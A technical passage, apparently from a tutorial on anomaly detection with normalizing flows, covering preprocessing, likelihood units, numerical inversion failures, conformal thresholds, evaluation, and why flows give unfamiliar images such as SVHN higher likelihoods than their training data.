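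*MaCow* (2019), a paper on another flow for images, points out that uniform noise makes the flow fit a flat density over each cube, which is difficult for a smooth model. One alternative is to learn the noise distribution with a second flow. When Kolesnikov and colleagues tried this in Jet, a model with 64 coupling layers and a 16-layer noise flow did not do significantly better than a plain 80-layer model, so uniform noise seems a reasonable default.

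Tabular data needs similar care, since rounded measurements repeat. Papamakarios and colleagues added noise to each column of a household power dataset, just wide enough to make identical values unlikely. They also removed a column with many exact zeros from that dataset, and five columns whose values recurred too often from a particle-physics dataset. Removing columns makes sense when comparing density models, but in anomaly detection a reading stuck at zero may be the fault the detector is meant to find, so it is better to check such columns with a separate rule than to discard them.

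Even with noise, likelihoods remain sensitive to tiny changes. *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2022) reports that changing some pixel values by a single level drastically lowers an image's likelihood while barely changing its content. New images should therefore go through the same resizing, compression and rounding as the training images. Otherwise, a camera software update could shift every score.

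### The logit transform and its Jacobian

Dinh and colleagues use the logit function in Real NVP to reduce effects at the boundaries of the pixel range. Papamakarios and colleagues use a symmetric version, which keeps both black and white away from infinity. For a noisy pixel value v between 0 and 256, it computes

a = λ + (1 − 2λ)·v/256

x = log(a / (1 − a))

with λ = 0.05 for CIFAR-10. The flow then models x. To get the density of the pixel values, one adds the log of the slope of this transform for every pixel:

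log p(v) = log p(x) + Σ_i [log((1 − 2λ)/256) − log a_i − log(1 − a_i)]

Adding the noise contributes nothing to this sum because a shift has a slope of 1, and dividing by 256 contributes the same amount for every image. The logit contribution varies. With λ = 0.05, a black pixel value contributes about 1.66 more than a mid-grey one, a difference of about 5,100 between an all-black and an all-mid-grey image of 3,072 values. A detector that omits the logit term ranks images by the density of their logit values, and this ranking can differ from the ranking by pixel density.

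Tabular data usually needs only standardization, which subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This adds the same constant to every row's log-likelihood, so it can't change the rows' ranking.

### Converting nats to bits per dimension

Training code usually reports the log-likelihood in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, and on whatever scale the inputs have. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, the density per dimension is 256 times higher than in grey levels. Since log₂ 256 = 8, the conversion is

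bits per dimension = 8 − log p(x) / (D·log 2)

A CIFAR-10 image with a log-likelihood of +9,659 nats scores 3.464 bits per dimension. D·log 2 is 3,072 × 0.693 ≈ 2,129, so the score is 8 − 9,659 / 2,129 ≈ 8 − 4.536 = 3.464. This is the average test score of the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Forgetting the 8 would give −4.536, an impossible value that the test above catches.

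With a logit transform, the conversion has two more terms. The fully connected Real NVP of Papamakarios and colleagues reached 2,576 nats on CIFAR-10 in logit space, which they convert to 4.53 bits per dimension:

| Term | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| −2,576 / (3,072 × log 2) | −1.21 |
| Dividing the pixel values by 256 | +8.00 |
| Squeezing the range to 0.05–0.95 | +0.15 |
| Slope of the logit, averaged over pixels and images | −2.41 |
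| Total | 4.53 |

### Training and its curves

Dinh and colleagues trained Real NVP by maximizing the likelihood of the noisy training data. They used the Adam optimizer, a form of gradient descent, with default settings, batches of 64 images and a mild penalty on the weights. They also added mirrored copies of the CIFAR-10 training images. Mirroring is suitable for a detector only if the mirrored images are also normal, which isn't true of printed labels or of parts that fit only one way round.

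In a healthy run on 8-bit images, the training and held-out curves both drop quickly to well below 8 bits per dimension and then flatten, with the held-out curve slightly higher. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 training images and 3.464 on test images. That gap of 0.078 bits per dimension amounts to about 166 nats per image, so a cutoff based on training scores would reject too many new normal images.

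The flow is overfitting when the held-out curve rises while the training curve keeps falling. Papamakarios and colleagues stopped training once the held-out likelihood had not improved for 30 passes through the data. Large flows can overfit even on big datasets. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained versions of Jet on 1.2 million small photographs. With 32 coupling layers and wide networks, going from two transformer blocks per network to six worsened the result from 4.01 to 4.34 bits per dimension. With narrow networks, the same change improved it from 4.03 to 3.95. They recommend adding data rather than shrinking or constraining the model, and a dataset more than ten times larger largely solved the problem. When normal examples are hard to get, as they may be for a detector that inspects one machine part, a smaller flow is the practical choice.

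A good held-out likelihood curve is weak evidence of how the flow will score anomalies. Theis and colleagues describe a mixture that draws 1% of its samples from a good model and 99% from a bad one. Its log-likelihood on normal data is at most log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats lower than the good model's, or about 0.002 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image. If the bad model generated images of house numbers, the mixture could give such images a very high density, and the held-out curve would barely change.

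Stopping earlier doesn't reliably help either. Nalisnick and colleagues tracked their Glow model throughout training and found no stage at which stopping would have prevented it from giving SVHN the higher likelihood. In *AltUB*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022) found that the performance of flow-based detectors for images of industrial parts is often unstable. They consider this a serious problem because there are usually no anomalies available for choosing the best version.

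### What an exact likelihood is exact about

A flow's likelihood is exact in the sense that the formula gives the model's own density at a given point without sampling or using a bound. That density may still be far from the true density of normal data, and the formula doesn't measure the difference.

The flow gives a density for a noisy copy of a digital image, not the exact probability of the image itself. Scoring adds random noise, as training does, so the same image gets a slightly different score each time. Suppose two noise draws give log-densities of −100 and −104. Their average, −102, estimates a lower bound on log Q(x), where Q(x) is the probability the model assigns to the digital image x. The log of the average density, about −100.7, estimates log Q(x) itself. Either can serve as a score if normal and new inputs are scored the same way. Averaging over several draws also makes an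 input near the cutoff less likely to pass or fail by chance.

The third limit is numerical. Computers store numbers to a fixed precision, and deep stacks of coupling layers can magnify the rounding errors.

### Exploding inverses

*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) studies flows that are invertible in exact arithmetic but not on a computer. Its simplest example repeats one layer that multiplies x2 by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After k layers, the original x2 has been scaled by 10^−k. In single precision, rounding erases its contribution after about eight layers. The inverse then multiplies the rounding errors by 10 at every layer and fails to recover x2. With an additive layer, which only shifts x2, the errors stay small.

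The inverse can magnify a rounding error by at most the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. Behrmann and colleagues prove that, for additive layers, a single limit on this factor holds for all inputs if the translation network has a bounded slope. An affine layer multiplies x2 by a factor that depends on x1, so its sensitivity to x1 grows with x2, and no single limit holds for all inputs. The volume term discourages extreme contraction only around the training data, but an anomaly detector also has to score inputs from elsewhere.

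To see how often this matters, they used a published Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to map images to latent vectors and back, then compared the results with the originals. They repeated the test with a Residual Flow, a different design that limits how far each layer can stretch or shrink distances.

| Images | Glow: infinite error | Glow: mean error otherwise | Residual Flow: infinite error |
|---|---|---|---|
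| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0% |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.00006 | 0% |
| Places (photographs of scenes) | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0% |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0% |
| tinyImageNet (photographs of objects) | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0% |
| Three kinds of random noise | 100% | – | 0% |

Glow reconstructed SVHN images of house numbers as accurately as images from its own training distribution, so this kind of numerical failure is unlikely to explain their high likelihood.

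Failures can also occur extremely close to normal data. Behrmann and colleagues tested flows trained on CelebA by searching the noise cube of a training image, which contains the points that dequantization noise could produce from it, for the point with the worst reconstruction. They found points that looked identical to the original image but made the inverse of an affine flow break down completely.

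Researchers disagree about how much a failed reconstruction matters for the score. Behrmann and colleagues argue that likelihoods on such inputs are not meaningful, because the change-of-variables formula requires an invertible map. Scoring, however, only runs the flow forwards. Xu and Campbell (2023), in *Embracing the chaos*, studied flows whose numerical errors grow exponentially with depth and found that the computed densities were often still accurate. They argue that an inaccurate path through the layers often stays close to the exact path of a slightly different starting point, so the score is nearly right if the log-density is smooth enough. Their main experiments used a different kind of flow, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive for image models with coupling layers. In a two-dimensional test by Behrmann and colleagues, an affine flow returned invalid numbers for the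 density itself outside the training region.

A failed reconstruction is best treated as a warning to check the score. A practical check has four steps:

1. Compute z = f(x) and x̂ = f⁻¹(z), using the same noisy x throughout.
2. Record the error ‖x − x̂‖ on held-out normal inputs, to learn what is usual.
3. Run the check on noise, on unrelated images and on any input that raises an alarm, and look for errors that are infinite or far above the usual range.
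4. Where the error is large, recompute the log-likelihood at higher precision. If the score changes enough to cross the cutoff, don't trust it.

The detector also needs an explicit rule for invalid (NaN) scores. In most programming languages, comparing NaN with a cutoff returns false, so a program that flags inputs scoring below the cutoff would accept inputs with invalid scores without warning.

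*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) uses a flow's reconstruction error as part of the anomaly score. In the Glow experiment above, the error alone would have caught noise and many textures but missed SVHN.

The simplest remedy is to limit how far each layer can shrink its input. Behrmann and colleagues restricted the scale factor to between 0.5 and 1, which did not worsen test performance on CIFAR-10. The restricted flow reached 3.50 bits per dimension, against 3.51 for the ordinary affine flow and 3.55 for an additive one. The restriction also prevented visible failures on the model's own samples, but the search within the noise cube still found inputs on which the flow failed. For unfamiliar inputs they recommend Residual Flows, for which that search found no failures.

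### Setting the threshold

With a trained flow, one scores a calibration set of normal inputs that played no part in training and picks the cutoff from those scores. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the cutoff is the value that 5% of the calibration log-likelihoods fall below. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes a version of this rule with a guarantee. Given n calibration scores, the p-value of a new input is

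(1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm when this is 0.05 or less. With 999 calibration inputs, that means at most 49 of them score as low as the new one. If the new input is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration set, the probability of an alarm is at most 5%, however badly the flow fits the data. The guarantee covers false alarms only and says nothing about how many anomalies the detector will catch.

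With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 examples. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over calibration sets. With about 1,000 examples, the actual long-run rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the p-values of different test inputs are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. An unrepresentative set therefore affects every later decision.

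### One tail or two

All of this assumes that anomalies have low likelihood. A two-sided rule drops the assumption and also raises an alarm when the likelihood is unusually high, with half of the permitted false alarms in each tail. (Typicality tests develop this idea further.) Suppose that normal and anomalous scores both follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and that both rules allow 5% false alarms. The detection rates are then:

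| Average anomaly score | Lower tail only | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below normal | 64% | 52% |
| Same as normal | 5% | 5% |
| 2 standard deviations above normal | 0.01% | 52% |

The two-sided rule misses some anomalies that the one-sided rule would catch when anomalies have lower likelihoods than normal data, as expected, but it avoids an almost total failure when they have higher likelihoods. This makes it a good choice when nobody knows whether the anomalies' likelihoods will be lower or higher. Neither rule helps when the anomalies' scores fall in the middle of the normal range.

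If examples of the relevant anomalies exist, one can check the direction of the score, meaning whether anomalies receive lower or higher likelihoods than normal data. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) did this for a filter that protects a classifier against thieves who send it many artificial queries and train a copy on its answers. The filter scores each query with a continuous flow, which transforms data by solving a differential equation instead of stacking coupling layers. The researchers knew that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign high likelihoods to SVHN, and they write that the direction "must be calibrated for the concrete data and model".

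A filter designed for intrusion detection in energy networks was instead tested on CIFAR-10. In a small sample, five ordinary images had log-likelihoods between 8,479 and 16,886, while five queries from an attack called MAZE had log-likelihoods between −1,504 and −1,349. Flagging low likelihoods was clearly the right choice for this attack. The result doesn't carry over to other anomalies, and the researchers warn that an attacker who knew about the filter could optimize queries to narrow the gap.

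### Anomalies hidden among the normal data

*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the usual assumption that training data is free of anomalies rarely holds, because the anomalies are typically unknown beforehand. Hidden anomalies in the training set make the flow assign a higher density to similar inputs, and those in the calibration set shift the threshold.

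*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines how hidden anomalies in the calibration data affect the cutoff. These anomalies usually score as less normal than the rest, so the detector flags too few inputs. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs are anomalies and have the 30 lowest likelihoods. A cutoff at the 50th lowest score then rejects only 20 of the 970 normal inputs, about 2% instead of the intended 5%, and the detector misses anomalies it could have caught. If the hidden anomalies instead score as more normal than the normal inputs, as house numbers do under a CIFAR-10 flow, all 50 of the lowest scores belong to normal inputs, and the false-alarm rate rises slightly above 5%.

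A simple precaution is to inspect the lowest-scoring "normal" examples by hand. *U-Flow* (2022), which presents a flow-based detector for industrial images, reports that the detector flagged barely visible fluff in the background of screw images labeled anomaly-free. Papamakarios and colleagues removed 11 records from a physics dataset because every column in them contained exactly −1000. Deleting every low-scoring example would be a mistake, though, because rare but legitimate inputs also score low, and without them the detector will reject similar ones later.

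Other methods deal with contamination during training. In *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2022), Qiu, Li and colleagues alternate between guessing which training examples are anomalies and updating the model, with one loss for the presumed normal examples and another for the presumed anomalies. They report consistent improvements on three image datasets, 30 tabular datasets and a video benchmark. *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2023) covers normalizing flows, scored by negative likelihood, among other models. Such methods rely on the current model to identify anomalies, so they could make detection worse if the model ranks anomalies as especially normal.

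### Testing the detector

AUROC measures how well the scores rank anomalies against normal inputs, but a detector in use has a single cutoff. In the FlowGuard experiments, the AUROC for the DisGUIDE attack was 1.000, so some cutoff would have separated attacks from ordinary queries almost perfectly. The cutoff that Schwarzer and colleagues had chosen still rejected 17% of ordinary queries. That figure comes from 200 ordinary queries in a single run, and sampling error alone allows a true rate of roughly 12% to 22%.

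A second common measure is the false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate, which is the fraction of normal inputs the detector rejects when the cutoff is set to catch 95% of the test anomalies. Papers on OOD detection often set the cutoff to accept 95% of normal inputs instead, and report the fraction of OOD inputs that also pass. The two numbers can differ a great deal, so checking which one a paper reports is worthwhile.

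Neither measure takes into account how rare anomalies are. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is an anomaly, and that a detector catches 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are anomalies, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the 99,900 normal inputs, or 4,995. The precision, the fraction of alarms that are real, is 95 / 5,090, or about 1.9%. In general,

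precision = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

where π is the fraction of inputs that are anomalies, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

Test sets with equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs hide this problem. Against MAZE, FlowGuard caught 96.5% of attack queries with 17% false alarms, and its precision was 85% on 200 attack queries and 200 ordinary ones. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, the same rates would give a precision of about 0.6%.

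When many inputs arrive together, the methods in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* can limit the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of alarms that are false. These methods also need a lot of calibration data if anomalies are rare. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 10%, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure raises a single alarm only if that input's p-value is 0.0001 or less, which again requires at least 9,999 calibration examples.

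All these measurements are misleading if the test anomalies influenced the design. Training many versions and reporting only the best test AUROC inflates the result, and doing so is more tempting when performance is as unstable as Kim and colleagues found. Suppose 20 versions all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the 20 will score about 0.86 on average, although none is better than the others. Using the test anomalies to choose the tail, the preprocessing, the stopping point or the cutoff also inflates the results. If some anomalies are available for tuning, the final test should use different ones, preferably of different kinds.

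## Cases where the likelihood ranks unfamiliar inputs wrongly

A one-sided cutoff works only if anomalies have lower likelihoods than normal inputs. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on pairs of image datasets that people easily tell apart. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10's photographs and another on FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing. They then computed each model's likelihoods for test images from its own dataset and from one it was not trained on. Their Glow was small enough to fit on a single GPU, but it modelled CIFAR-10 almost as well as the original Glow.

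| Glow trained on | Its training images | Its test images | Unfamiliar test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Lower values mean higher likelihood, so both models rank the unfamiliar images above images from the dataset they were trained on. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the gap is 1.075 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is about 2,290 nats per image, which corresponds to a density about 10^994 times higher. The gap between CIFAR-10's training and test images is only 166 nats, yet even that is enough to make a cutoff unreliable. For the smaller greyscale images, the gap of 1.125 bits per dimension comes to about 611 nats per image.

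A few extreme images could distort an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted the scores of individual images. The whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher likelihood. Glow trained on CelebA also gave SVHN the higher likelihood. Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN and, by a modest margin, to CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100. Real NVP behaved the same way. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow that year, so a bug in one group's code is an unlikely explanation.

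The CIFAR-10 flow is a decent model of SVHN's house numbers. A Glow trained on SVHN itself reaches 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, only 0.332 better than the CIFAR-10 flow. The choice of test images affects the score more than the choice of training data here, changing it by more than a full bit per dimension.

### The same pairs in both directions

Kirichenko and colleagues measured the AUROC of Real NVP and Glow, using each image set in turn as the normal data. In the table, A is the first set in each pair and B is the second.

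| Pair (A, B) | Trained on A: Real NVP | Trained on A: Glow | Trained on B: Real NVP | Trained on B: Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 | 0.677 | 0.691 |

An AUROC of 0.060 means a random house-number image has a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 photograph 94% of the time. If both sets of scores were Gaussian with equal spread, a low-likelihood cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs would catch fewer than 1 in 10,000 house-number images.

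The near-perfect results in the reverse direction mostly reflect the same likelihood ordering. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Real NVP gave SVHN the highest likelihood whether it was trained on SVHN, CelebA or CIFAR-10. A flow trained on SVHN looks like an excellent detector because its normal data happen to be the images that all three flows rank highest.

Adding the table's AUROCs for the two directions gives a rough measure of how much the training data matter. If they had no effect on how a flow ranks two sets of images, the sum would be 1, because every pair of images ranked correctly in one direction would be ranked wrongly in the other. A perfect detector would score 2. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the sum is 1.04 with Real NVP and 1.05 with Glow; for FashionMNIST and MNIST, it is 1.11 and 1.13. AUROC changes little near its extremes, so these sums understate the benefit of training,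 such as the third of a bit that SVHN gains, but that benefit is still far too small to reverse the ranking.

CIFAR-10 and CelebA give higher sums, 1.24 and 1.22. Their likelihoods overlap heavily under either flow, so the small advantage from training on a set is enough to rank that set slightly higher. The resulting AUROCs, between 0.53 and 0.69, are still too low for a useful detector, and a two-sided cutoff would not help much because of the overlap. The AUROCs for FashionMNIST against NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, fall between the extremes, at 0.721 for Real NVP and 0.802 for Glow.

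A more drastic experiment also suggests that the training images have little influence on the ranking. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, used a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 to rank the test images by density. They then retrained the model on only the lowest-density tenth of the training images and ranked the test images again. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders, rounded to 1.00. When they trained Glow on only the single lowest-density image, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.89 and 0.84 at two points in training.

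### Splitting the likelihood into its two terms

To see where SVHN's high likelihood came from, Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the latent and volume terms separately for the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the latent term, as a detector would need, but its clearly higher volume term more than made up the difference. Since only the scale networks make the volume term vary between images, their outputs must be larger on SVHN images.

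The volume term therefore seemed a likely cause, and Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by training a constant-volume Glow, in which the coupling layers only shift their inputs. This model also assigned SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's training images. With the volume term fixed, a higher likelihood can come only from a latent vector closer to the origin. The latent term, which had ranked the two datasets correctly in the ordinary Glow, now ranked them wrongly by itself.

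Likelihood inversion therefore doesn't require a varying volume term. The volume term may still contribute to inversion in an ordinary Glow, since constant-volume flows can't fit every distribution and this one may have failed for a different reason. How the log-likelihood divides between the volume term and the Gaussian term also depends on the map a flow has learned, because in more than one dimension many maps turn the same data density into the same Gaussian. Two flows could therefore assign the same likelihood to every input even if SVHN's high likelihood came mainly from the volume term in one and the Gaussian term in the other.

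Nalisnick and colleagues also considered whether the inversion occurs because layers can expand volume without limit. Glow's published code computes the scale factor with a sigmoid, which keeps it below 1, so a coupling layer can only shrink volume. The inversion persisted with this version too.

### Blank images, noise and repeated training

Images with no content can also outrank the training data, so the problem is not limited to house numbers. Under the CIFAR-10 flow, a uniform grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, a log-likelihood about 6,120 nats above that of the average CIFAR-10 test image. Under the FashionMNIST flow, an all-black image scored 0.339 bits per dimension.

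Random images had the opposite result, with 15.773 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 flow and 8.686 under the FashionMNIST flow. Both flows therefore gave noise a lower density than a uniform distribution would, since that scores 8. This shows that flows don't assign high density to every unfamiliar input. It also means that reversing the score would not fix the detector. The reversed score would separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of about 0.94, but it would rank noise as more normal than images from either dataset.

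The wrong ranking could also come from a single training run that ended in a bad solution. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models from different starting parameters and averaged their likelihoods, but the gap barely changed. This is a strict test because the log of the average of five densities is at most log 5 ≈ 1.6 nats below the log of the highest one, so a single model that gives an image a very high density determines the result. The experiment makes a bad starting point an unlikely cause, but it doesn't test whether disagreement among the models could reveal unfamiliar images.

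Overfitting is also an unlikely cause, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. In *OOD Detection with immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) reproduced the inversion with SVHN for the plain likelihood of Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. They also stopped training Glow early and detected unfamiliar images almost perfectly in most dataset pairs, but their main score was the size of the gradients that an image produces in the network's parameters.

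The networks do have the capacity to tell the image sets apart. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Real NVP to raise the likelihood of one set while lowering that of another until its log-likelihood fell below a threshold, which was −100,000 nats for colour images. This separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and FashionMNIST from MNIST, in both directions. The separation didn't extend to other data, though. A flow trained to reject CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and one trained to reject SVHN gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

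### Models other than flows

Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the two main comparisons with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. Both models gave MNIST higher likelihoods than FashionMNIST, and SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. Neither uses coupling layers or needs an invertible network, so the design of flows can't be the only cause. Their PixelCNN also assigns a probability to each possible grey level, so the wrong ranking isn't just an artefact of continuous densities.

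Different kinds of model even rank individual images similarly. Lu, Hao and Chen compared rankings of the CIFAR-10 test images from PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, and from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, although the diffusion model had been trained on ImageNet.

### Flows tested in 2026

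Two papers report results for newer kinds of flow. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested a Residual Flow and trained a new Glow for comparison. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tested a continuous flow. The table gives the AUROC of the likelihood alone.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Residual Flow | Glow | Continuous flow |
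|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.081 | 0.105 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.179 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.514 | 0.496 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.741 | 0.728 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.980 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.736 | – |

The pattern for colour images is the same as in 2020. Of the models in the table, the Residual Flow inverts the ranking most strongly, even though its limits on stretching and shrinking avoid the numerical failures that affect Glow on some unfamiliar images. A numerically stable inverse evidently doesn't improve the ranking.

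The inversion also appeared in the continuous flow, whose training doesn't maximize likelihood, so maximum-likelihood training can't be the only cause. Bomatter and colleagues used flow matching, which mixes a training image with Gaussian noise and trains a network, by mean squared error, to predict the direction from the noise to the image. They computed likelihoods only after training, by following the flow from the image back to the noise. They also trained five such flows and subtracted the variance of the five log-likelihoods from their mean, a correction that Choi, Jang and Alexander Alemi had proposed. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised the AUROC to 0.332, still well below chance.

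Published results conflict for FashionMNIST against MNIST. Kim and Yoon list it among the pairs on which the likelihood is known to fail, but in their own experiments the likelihood works moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.880 for the Residual Flow and 0.736 for Glow. Kirichenko and colleagues had measured 0.133 with Glow. Kim and Yoon enlarged the images from 28×28 to 32×32 pixels, copied the single grey channel into three, and used a Glow with a different number of layers, but they did not test which of these changes mattered.

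Resizing alone can determine how well a detector appears to separate two image sets. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the lower-resolution images and 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution ones. Enlarging blurs the images, which makes them trivial to tell apart from the others. A result for a pair of image sets is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the images were preprocessed.

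### Damaged versions of normal images

Comparing whole image collections is a rather artificial test, since few detectors for photographs of animals will receive pictures of house numbers. Damaged images are a more realistic concern. Bomatter and colleagues applied 19 kinds of damage, at several levels of severity, to CIFAR-10 test images and scored the damaged images with the continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10.

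| Damage | AUROC of the likelihood |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, impulse, shot or speckle noise | 1.00 |
| Frost | 0.81 |
| Brightness | 0.68 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 |
| Fog | 0.33 |
| Defocus or motion blur | 0.26 |
| Gaussian or zoom blur | 0.20 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.19 |

The likelihood detected all four kinds of noise almost perfectly, but its AUROC was below 0.5 for eight of the 19 kinds of damage. Photographs that were blurred or had reduced contrast usually scored as more normal than the intact ones. This matches the 2018 results for noise and blank images. The damaged images show the same animals and vehicles as the intact ones, so the ranking can be inverted even when the subject is familiar. A detector meant to detect when a factory camera drifts out of focus could raise fewer alarms after the fault than before it.

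### Transformer-based flows

The strongest recent flows for images use transformers. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduced one of them, TarFlow, which reached 2.99 bits per dimension on 64×64 ImageNet images, compared with 3.81 for Glow. The improvement is almost 7,000 nats over the 12,288 dimensions of each image.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether TarFlow or its successor STARFlow gives unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than its training data. Nothing obvious in their design would prevent this. *STARFlow* describes TarFlow as an autoregressive flow that uses transformers as its prediction networks and alternates the order of the image's pieces from layer to layer. It therefore still achieves high likelihood by predicting one part of an image from another, as a coupling layer does.

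Results for related transformer models are not encouraging. In experiments by Lu, Hao and Chen, iGPT, a transformer that predicts images pixel by pixel, ranked CIFAR-10 test images much as PixelCNN++ did, with a correlation of 0.75. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator, can also fail badly at detecting unfamiliar images. Anyone who builds a detector on TarFlow should first check whether it gives unfamiliar images lower likelihoods than normal ones. A blank image, a blurred normal image and an image of pure noise make a simple initial test.

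## How the scale and translation networks cause wrong rankings

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the coupling layers. They argue that the scale and translation networks learn to predict pixels in ways that work on almost any image, so training on one set of images also raises the likelihood of many others.

Maximum-likelihood training does not prevent this. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density p, training set, and finite set of other images, there is another density that equals p on every training image and is at least c on the others, however large c is. They keep p unchanged in balls around the training images, small enough to contain at most half of the total probability, and move the rest into regions of total volume 1/(2c) around the other images, where the density is then at least c. Both densities give the training set the same likelihood,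 so which kind a flow learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning what its networks learn most easily.

### What the two networks have to predict

Kirichenko and colleagues write the coupling layer as

y2 = (x2 + t(x1))·exp(s(x1))

This layer is the same as before, except that it shifts before it scales. Its prediction of x2 is therefore −t instead of −t·exp(−s).

The output y2 is the prediction error multiplied by exp(s), so when the scale network outputs a large s, y2 stays small only if the translation network predicts well.

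Both networks take only x1 as input and apply the same rules to every image, whether or not it resembles the training data. Suppose the scale network has learned to output 3 for a pixel whose neighbours agree and 1 for a pixel whose neighbours differ, and that the prediction errors are as small as these values assume. If the neighbours agree at 80% of the pixels in one image and at 50% in another, the average s is 2.6 in the first and 2.0 in the second. A layer that changes 1,536 values then adds about 920 nats more to the first image's log-likelihood than to the second's, or 0.43 bits per dimension. This can happen when the first image is a house number and the second is a training photograph, even if the networks predict both correctly.

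### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

A checkerboard mask lets a layer predict each pixel it changes from neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar colours. To see whether the networks rely on this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small Real NVP with two coupling layers on FashionMNIST and displayed the outputs of s and t as images. The predictions closely matched the changed pixels in pictures of clothing and in MNIST digits, which the flow had never seen. The scale outputs were largest in the background and in large patches of one colour, where a pixel surrounded by black is almost certainly black.

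In a larger Real NVP trained on 64×64 ImageNet photographs, the first layers' predictions also closely resembled the input, both for ImageNet photographs and for CelebA faces. This flow gives CelebA and SVHN higher likelihoods than ImageNet. Channel masks do not prevent the shortcut, because after the squeeze operation a layer that copies half of the channels can still predict the other half from adjacent pixels.

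These displays show what the networks predict, but not how much the predictions contribute to the score. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) provide some of the missing measurements in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*. They trained small Glow models on patches of 8×8 pixels, too small to hold most whole objects. The likelihoods from these models had a correlation above 0.95 with those of the full Glow. A much simpler score had a correlation above 0.83 with the full Glow's likelihoods. It takes the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood, uses a histogram to find how common that difference is, and adds up the logarithms of these frequencies.

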